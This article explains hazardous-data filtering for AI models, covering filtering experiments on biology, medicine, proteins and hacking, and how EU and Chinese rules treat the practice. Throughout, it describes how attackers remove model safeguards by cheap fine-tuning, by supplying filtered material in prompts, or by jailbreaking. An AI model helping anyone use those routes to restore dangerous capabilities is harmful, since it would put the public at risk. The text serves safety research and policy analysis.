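# Hazardous-data filtering in AI regulation and codes of practice

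## What hazardous-data filtering is and how a rule can ask for it

Hazardous-data filtering is the removal, before training, of material that could teach an artificial intelligence model dangerous skills, such as material on weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks. The aim is to keep the model from ever acquiring the knowledge, rather than to make it withhold knowledge it has. Governments, standards bodies and developers have written the practice into scattered documents, some binding and many not, and they often use "filtering" to mean something else.

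### How a model learns, and what a filter takes away

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a training corpus, the text the model will learn from, which today runs to hundreds of millions of documents or more. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely next time. A model that trains on enough virology papers gets better at predicting how sentences about viruses continue, which requires encoding a good deal of virology. Nobody has a reliable way to remove that knowledge afterwards.

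A filter acts before any of this happens. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for biology and published the details in *Deep Ignorance*, which makes it a convenient example.

They first defined the hazard. "Dangerous biology" is too vague for a computer to search for, so they used as a proxy the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its six topics include bioweapons and bioterrorism, techniques for modifying viruses, and pathogens altered to spread more easily or cause worse illness. Experts chose questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to knowledge an attacker would need.

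The researchers next screened the corpus by keyword, which took little computing power. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the corpus without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. The classifier gave each document a probability of being hazardous, and the researchers removed those above a set threshold. This stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

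The choices made at each of those steps change what the model loses. In the final phase of training, where the corpus is richer in specialist text, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier as a second check reduced this to 4.96%. Most of the difference was over-removal, the loss of harmless or useful documents that a filter wrongly classes as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. A rule that only requires developers to "filter hazardous data" would permit either version, as well as many weaker ones.

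The line is hard to draw because much of the material is dual-use knowledge, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, one WMDP-Bio question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and gene therapy researchers need the answer. The same difficulty applies across CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risks they pose), and it is probably worse for cyberattack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes offensive hacking and defensive security skills as closely intertwined, and treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking at all without also damaging defensive skills.

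### Other kinds of filtering

Developers filter training data for many reasons, most of them unrelated to weapons. They remove duplicates and gibberish to improve quality. They also remove copyrighted works, personal data and illegal material. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, lists filters for personal information and for intellectual property among its safeguards. Its entry for information security describes a test of the finished model's offensive cyber capabilities rather than a data filter.

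The same split appears in regulation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has one field for measures that respect copyright holders' opt-outs and another for measures that remove illegal content, with child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as the main examples. Removing a published paper on virus transmission from the training data would fall under neither field.

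China's filtering rule mainly targets other kinds of content. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, orders service providers to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information. An appendix lists 29 categories of such information, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination by ethnicity or region, disclosure of trade secrets and infringement of privacy. Some categories are related to hazardous data, such as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but none names weapons design, pathogens or hacking techniques.

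A further kind of filtering targets how a model behaves rather than what it can do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) separates filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. To reduce misalignment, a developer might remove some of the stories in which AI systems turn on people, or remove texts that explain how researchers test models for deception. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the example of data worth filtering is text that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misstates how the model reached its answer.

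Hazardous-data filtering is easy to confuse with other kinds of filtering because they use much the same methods and differ only in what they target. The Commission's template mentions blacklists, keywords and classifiers, and the Chinese standard mentions keywords, classification models and manual spot checks. But a developer could run all the other filters well and still have a complete library of pathogen research in its corpus.

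### Why open-weight models draw the most attention

Most people use AI models through a company's website or programming interface, and the model stays on the company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. According to *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot see what users ask, put a filter between users and the model, stop anyone from retraining it, or recall the copies.

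The most common safeguard inside a model is refusal training, a late stage in which the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, and a user who has the weights can train the refusals away. This is a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains a released model further to remove its safeguards or restore a missing capability. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed methods for making safeguards resist such attacks and found that several hundred training steps or fewer could consistently defeat those methods.

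Not every user needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This is somewhat harder with the largest models, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

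Filtering is attractive here because it does not depend on anyone keeping control of the model. Tse and colleagues argue that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. That is true, but an attacker can still try to teach the capability from scratch or paste the missing information into a prompt. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtered models withstood far more hostile training than models with other safeguards, but they could readily use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering therefore makes an attack harder, and how much harder depends on how easily the attacker can get the missing text elsewhere.

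Filtering is still relevant to closed models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility of two versions of a model, a filtered one for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. But a company that keeps its weights private has other tools and can correct a mistake after release. The developer of an open-weight model has to put most of its protection in place before release. Open models are also no longer far behind closed ones. Kim put the average gap at roughly three months in March 2026.

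### The forms a rule can take

A public authority or industry body can ask developers to filter in at least seven ways, which differ in how much discretion they leave the developer and how enforceable they are. In the examples below, the documents that single out dangerous capabilities are voluntary, and those with legal or administrative force mostly don't single them out.

**Naming filtering as an example.** The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models (the companies or bodies that develop them and place them on the market) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. The code of practice sets out one way to do so. Its Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations appropriate to the risk and lists eight examples, the first of which is filtering and cleaning training data. A provider that signs the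 code may choose other examples from the list. Providers may also decline to sign and demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Providers must therefore mitigate the risks, but they do not have to use filtering. Lawyers and policy researchers would call this a process rule, which requires the developer to assess risks, choose measures and justify the choice.

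**Recommending it.** American guidance has been more direct about the hazard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers exclude training examples, such as biological sequence data, that could produce capabilities open to misuse. This is hazardous-data filtering in the full sense, but the suggestion is one bullet point in an appendix to the second public draft of voluntary guidelines. The UK government had made a similar suggestion before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), part of an effort to get leading companies to publish their safety policies, included among useful practices "data input controls and audits" to find and remove data likely to increase dangerous capabilities. Neither document is binding on developers.

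**Requiring disclosure.** A rule can let developers decide whether to filter but require them to tell the public what they did. The European Commission template takes this approach and binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that release models under open-source licences. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the template's mandatory field on content removal covers only illegal content, and the instructions exclude "data selection practices". A provider that had filtered out lawful but hazardous virology material could mention it under "other information", which is optional.

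**A rule can set a threshold for the data.** Under the Chinese standard, a service provider samples each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. This rule is prescriptive, meaning that it tells the developer which measure to take, and an inspector can check the records. Its legal force is less clear. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) classes the standard as "recommended". But the standard's introduction describes it as support for the filing and registration of AI services, so a company that needs to register has a practical reason to comply. CSET's translators questioned how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

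**Requiring a result.** An outcome standard specifies what the finished model must or must not do and lets the provider choose how to achieve it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China also set a standard of this kind, which requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of the listed risks. Filtering the corpus may help a provider reach that figure, but so may refusal training, and the test results cannot show which method was responsible. The difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals more easily than they can restore the missing data. An outcome standard aimed at weapons-relevant capability would have to test the model after an attempt to remove its safeguards.

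**Making filtering a condition of release.** A rule could require a developer to filter, or show that it had done something equally durable, before publishing a model's weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes close to this. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced it jointly. Models in its middle "yellow zone" carry risks that are tolerable only if developers build in mitigations during development and hosting platforms take further measures. Even then, release should be staged or restricted. The framework names training-data curation as the leading candidate among the earliest mitigations, but it does not make filtering compulsory for the yellow zone. The whole framework is voluntary, and developers decide which zone their own models fall in.

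**Restricting access to the data itself.** Developers don't have to filter out hazardous text that never reaches the open web. A small existing example is the collection of biology papers from which O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist. It concentrates the material they wanted to exclude, and its creators share it only with researchers who register and apply. The creators chose this restriction themselves, and no law requires it. It covers only the compilation, not other copies of the same papers.

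## What experiments show about filtering

Researchers usually test a filter by training at least two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and comparing them. This takes a lot of computing power, so most of the tests below use small models. Their results fairly consistently show that filtering weakens a model's knowledge of the removed subject and leaves most other abilities intact. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts once outsiders have the weights.

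### What a filtered model fails to learn

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed of these tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size) on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the filtered models, the researchers removed every document that the keyword blocklist caught in the main phase of pretraining, 8.42% of the total. The stricter and looser versions differed only in the final phase. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Otherwise a filtered model might have done worse simply because it had trained on less text. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

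The result was hard to measure because test-taking shortcuts can raise scores on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

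The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they knew less than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge further. Circuit breaking is a safeguard developers add after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss from filtering, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing this much data could have effects that standard tests miss. There was also not much knowledge to suppress, because the researchers trained their models only until they reached about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, not far above the score from the longest-answer trick.

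Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on CBRN material and got a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. The 2.9-point drop is still small, and the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. The paper describes the model only as medium-sized and doesn't give the share of data removed, so its result is hard to compare with the one from *Deep Ignorance*.

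For anyone writing a rule, Chen and colleagues' more useful finding may be that a classifier can score well on test documents and still fail in use. They compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what to flag, but it was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used it as a second stage after a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer could therefore report an excellent accuracy score for a filter that did nothing useful, and an inspector could confirm the score. Only testing the trained model would show whether the filter worked.

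A filter can also work on pieces smaller than a document. If one paragraph of a long article is hazardous, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a classifier that marks individual tokens, which the training procedure then hides or skips. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

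Hiding the medical tokens left the largest model about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, and did no visible damage to their knowledge of less related subjects.

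One worry about filtering is that a model trained without material on a subject may not recognise the subject well enough to refuse questions about it. After some training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens hidden refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering whole documents may therefore make refusal training harder.

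### How attackers can get the knowledge back

The case for filtering open-weight models depends heavily on one attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained the finished models twice through the documents used to build the blocklist, for a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

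The filtered models' biothreat knowledge also did not improve when the researchers retrained them on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off. Organisations routinely retrain open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a weaker safeguard.

Filtering's advantage over other safeguards varies a good deal between experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*.

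The protection looks cheap to remove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a full attack like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be scarcer than computing, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to build, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless proxy. That argument is plausible for know-how that only a few specialists hold, but much weaker for hazards that anyone can look up in published papers.

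When excluded data is freely available, others can later train a filtered model on it. This has been tested with a biological sequence model, a type of model that learns from DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Some developers have withheld viruses from such models. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

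Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for proteins. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on public protein sequences, with and without viruses. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered agreement on viral proteins by 0.124 on average and did not affect agreement on other proteins.

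The effect varied widely between virus families. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Agreement for the influenza family fell by only 0.018, although the filter had removed every influenza protein. The models tended to lose most on the viruses that the unfiltered version handled best, so a filter may have little effect where a model already performs poorly. A regulator who saw only the average could easily conclude that the filter worked on influenza.

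Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost less than $80. Permitted data also helped. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still scored higher.

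It is unclear whether the effect of filtering lasts longer in larger models. The protein and medical experiments both found that larger models lose more from filtering. In the protein experiments, larger models also needed more retraining to recover, even as a share of their original training, but in the medical experiments that share fell as the models grew. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every protein model the same number of training tokens, while the larger medical models trained on more.

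Researchers have also tried combining filtering with other methods. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, hoping to make the true version harder to learn, but this gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi had more success with medical knowledge in *DETER* (2026). They alternated training on a filtered corpus with updates to the weights that made medical text harder to predict. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone. The result is promising, but it concerns one fairly small model and a harmless subject.

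An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstract, every defence they tested failed.

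### Hacking skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The biology filters above mostly target facts. Hacking is more of a skill, and figures from one very large model suggest that skills are harder to filter out.

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house hacking test. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have gained over K3.

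In the realistic tasks that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model receives the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but a tool that still works about four times out of five would hardly deter someone who can try many targets.

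These numbers do not test pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that the company took an existing model and trained it further. Maier reports that the cuts came during mid-training and reinforcement learning. Mid-training follows the main phase of pretraining and uses more specialist data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anything K3 had already learned about hacking presumably stayed in the weights.

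Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. Maier says the company traced the skill to security content in general data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The score stayed at 81%, which is not very surprising. Finding an exploitable flaw takes close reading of code, an understanding of how programs use memory, and persistence after failed attempts, and a model can learn all of these from ordinary programming. Reinforcement learning makes filtering harder still, because a model can discover through practice a technique that no document in its training data describes.

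O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation of why filters work better on some targets than on others. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Tendencies such as writing toxic text don't depend on precise knowledge, and other researchers' attempts to filter them out sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Hacking needs both specific facts and general ability, so it fits neither category neatly. In a post about GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

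The Kimi figures are consistent with that view but don't establish it. Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant material, or K3 may already have had most of the necessary knowledge. Telling these explanations apart would require training a second K3 from the start without security material, which would be extremely expensive for a model of that size.

### Frontier scale, search tools and reasoning

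Among the models in the pretraining experiments above whose size is public, the largest has 6.9 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models in those experiments, which is encouraging, but a more capable model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

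The developers of the largest models are best placed to settle this. Several say they filter training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues noted when they published *Deep Ignorance* that none of them had described their filtering methods, how much data they removed or the measured effect on the model. Moonshot has since published a comparison of training with and without filtering, though only for the later stages.

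None of these experiments gave a filtered model a search tool and a long task. The closest was the test with paper abstracts, in which the researchers gave the model the right passage. A real agent would have to find the passage, judge its reliability and combine it with others, which is harder, but current agents are good at this kind of work. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little where dangerous information is easy to search for, because a person could run the same search. This seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and help a novice work out why a procedure failed.

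These experiments also did not test whether a model could reason its way back to a removed fact. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had not been trained to follow instructions or work through long problems, and the questions they answered mainly test recall. A recall test could miss the problem, because a model that fails to remember a fact might still work it out when given more time. The protein models' partial recovery after training on non-viral data suggests that permitted material may make up for some of what a filter removes. Tse and colleagues note that research has not yet established which training content produces which capabilities, so a developer cannot look up what else to remove.

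## Filtering in the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act leaves the choice of safeguards to providers, and the voluntary Code of Practice offers data filtering only as an example. Neither specifies which data developers must remove. Providers of a few open-weight models may still find filtering hard to avoid, because the Code also requires safeguards that withstand attack.

### From Article 55 to the Code

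Article 55(1) of the Act sets the binding duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) does not include filtering in its list of what these providers must do: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

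The duty covers few models, because a model must both count as general-purpose and present systemic risk. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) sets out three routes to the systemic-risk classification: the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train the model, technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission designates the model.

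Models with published weights remain in scope. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Code sets out how providers can meet these duties in practice. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and finished in July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe the safety and security chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, but say that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore still find a signatory in breach.

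The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as other non-signatories. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed, which is true by number, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models, for which filtering matters most.

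A provider that does not sign the Code must satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means", according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary on the first draft, *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024). Freshfields expected the final Code to heavily influence how the Commission reads the Act. If it does, a non-signatory that publishes its model's weights will probably face much the same questions about its safeguards as a signatory, though unlike a signatory it can dispute the Code's wording.

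### The wording of Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 sets out a requirement and then lists examples. Signatories must implement safety mitigations that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and must take into account the model's release and distribution strategy. The Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) as examples of adversarial pressure.

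In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so an "appropriate" mitigation must be robust. The list that follows opens with "Examples of safety mitigations are", so the measures on it are not compulsory. A signatory can therefore meet the robustness requirement without filtering data.

Summaries of the Code sometimes make filtering sound like a requirement, when the Code gives it as an example. *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that safety measures "must be integrated throughout the model's lifecycle" and lists filtering first among them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) is more accurate, saying that appropriate mitigation "can include" filtering and cleaning training data.

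The Code's example of filtering is the removal of misleading written reasoning, which concerns a model's propensities, or tendencies. An appendix to the Code separates these from capabilities, listing deception and misalignment with human intent as propensities and CBRN and offensive cyber skills as capabilities. The Code introduces the example with "e.g.", so removing virology papers would also count as filtering. But a provider that removed only misleading reasoning traces, and no virology papers, could truthfully report that it had used the first mitigation on the list.

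### What changed between the drafts

The drafting took about nine months. The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), the second on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they had focused on clarifications, essential details and proportionality, and warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily settled.

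The third draft required more than the final text does. Its commitment on safety mitigations required signatories to use "proportionate and state-of-the-art" measures to bring systemic risk down to an acceptable level, and then to reduce it further "as appropriate". The final commitment requires only appropriate mitigations that make the risk acceptable. "State of the art" still appears in the recitals and in the glossary's definition of "appropriate", where it is one way to meet the standard, alongside best practice and more innovative methods.

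That change weakens the case for reading a filtering duty into the Code. Under the third draft, someone could have argued that a provider broke its commitment by using methods weaker than the best available filter. That argument would have been hard to support at the time, because *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) did not appear until August 2025, a month after the final Code.

The third draft also contained no key performance indicators, and the chairs told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. An indicator would have been the natural place to set a numerical target, such as how far a model's score on a weapons-knowledge test must fall. Without one, a provider cannot tell from the Code in advance how much filtering would be enough.

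In the third draft, the chairs acknowledged that commitments might need adapting for developers who freely release a model's weights, because those developers have different tools for controlling risk. The final Measure 5.1 briefly addresses this by making the release strategy part of the test of whether a mitigation is appropriate.

### Can an open-weight developer avoid filtering?

That wording supports an argument that filtering is sometimes compulsory in practice. On this argument, robustness is mandatory, most of the listed mitigations stop being robust once anyone can download the model, and filtering is one of the few that do not. The table shows whether each of the Code's eight examples would stay robust in that case.

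| Example in Measure 5.1 | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Keeps some effect until someone supplies the missing material |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | Works only where the person running the model chooses to use it |
| Changing behaviour, for instance by training refusals | An attacker can remove refusals with a short period of fine-tuning |
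| Staging access | Delays the risk, but ends when the weights come out |
| Tools that help others reduce risk | Help responsible hosts and companies, and an attacker can ignore them |
| High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees | Might last in principle, but remain a research goal for large language models |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Do little about a private copy |
| Other emerging mitigations | Depends on the method |

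The last row is the main way to avoid the argument's conclusion, because it allows unlearning, circuit breaking and methods that make a model harder to retrain. In the published experiments, these have mostly withstood fine-tuning less well than filtering, but the Code does not rank the methods, and a provider with a better one could rely on that instead.

A provider also does not need to mitigate a risk that is already acceptable, so it can release a model with little weapons-relevant capability unfiltered. Another option is to keep the weights private, in which case the provider's safeguards mainly have to withstand jailbreaks, plus fine-tuning if it sells that as a service. Filtering may also fail to make a model "sufficiently robust", as Measure 5.1 requires, because an attacker who has the missing text can retrain the model cheaply or paste the text into a prompt. Whether a filtered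 model meets this requirement depends on the attacker the provider has in mind, and the measure does not specify one.

The last point could reverse the argument, because under the Code a provider should not publish the weights if neither filtering nor any other measure is robust enough. The argument therefore holds for a fairly narrow group of models: those that would have dangerous capability if trained on everything, whose developers intend to publish the weights, and whose danger depends on text that is hard to find elsewhere. Biology seems to fit these conditions better than hacking, given how much hacking skill Kimi K3.1 Pro kept after Moonshot's cuts.

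### Provisions that strengthen the expectation

Several other parts of the Code are relevant to how much a provider would have to do. Two are recitals, which guide interpretation but do not create commitments.

Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Filtering can reasonably be called state of the art for limiting biological knowledge in open-weight models. The case is weaker for the largest models, because nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

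Recital (f) encourages targeted methods, for example reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A crude filter would conflict with this aim, so the recital favours checking documents with a classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did, over relying on a blocklist alone. It also favours alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, which gives a provider grounds for not filtering at all.

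Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather background information on each risk and lists reviewing training data as one of eight suggested methods. The Code's example is a search for poisoning or tampering, meaning data that someone has planted or altered to corrupt the model. A provider could use the same review to count documents on pathogen design, but is not required to. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the model-sharing company Hugging Face welcomed the corresponding measure for recognising that training data shapes risk.

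Measures 4.1 and 4.2 have more force, because they determine whether a model can go on the market. For each of four specified risks, including CBRN and cyber offence, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one above the model's current level. Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around or disabling the mitigations. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars them from proceeding until it is.

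Letting providers define their own risk tiers is the Code's weak point. A provider could set its CBRN tier so high that it would never need a filter, and the AI Office would have to challenge the justification.

Companies could also use competition as an excuse. Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which address whether to advance a model's capabilities when competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). This guidance matters for open-weight models because their developers can often point to a similar model that anyone can already download.

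Finally, signatories must submit a Model Report to the AI Office before release. Measure 7.1 requires the report to give a high-level description of the training method and data, and Measure 7.3 requires it to describe every safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a more detailed description, which the AI Office can request, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A provider that relies on filtering therefore has to explain the filter to the regulator, though it can leave sensitive details out of the published version. But the Code does not require the most useful figures, such as the share of documents removed, the rate of over-removal, or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

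### An example: interface first, weights later

Suppose a signatory is training a large language model and plans to sell access through an API, then publish the weights six months later. This plan is similar to a form of staged access suggested in Measure 5.1, in which the weights are not available for download at first.

The company has defined a CBRN tier at which a model gives meaningful help to someone with basic laboratory training. Tests near the end of training show that the model has reached this tier, so the company must show that the risk is acceptable with mitigations in place. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on prompts and responses, and limits some biology functions to vetted customers. If these measures withstand serious jailbreaking attempts, the company can reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable for release through an interface.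 Under the Code, the AI Office would have little reason to object that the company did not filter the training data.

The Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. One such condition is publishing the weights, because anyone could then run the model without the classifiers or customer vetting and train away its refusals.

Six months later the company has to reassess the risk. Measure 7.6 uses the phrase "deliberate change to a model" for updates that a provider must finish before release. The company would have a weak case if it argued that it had made no such change because the weights are the same as before.

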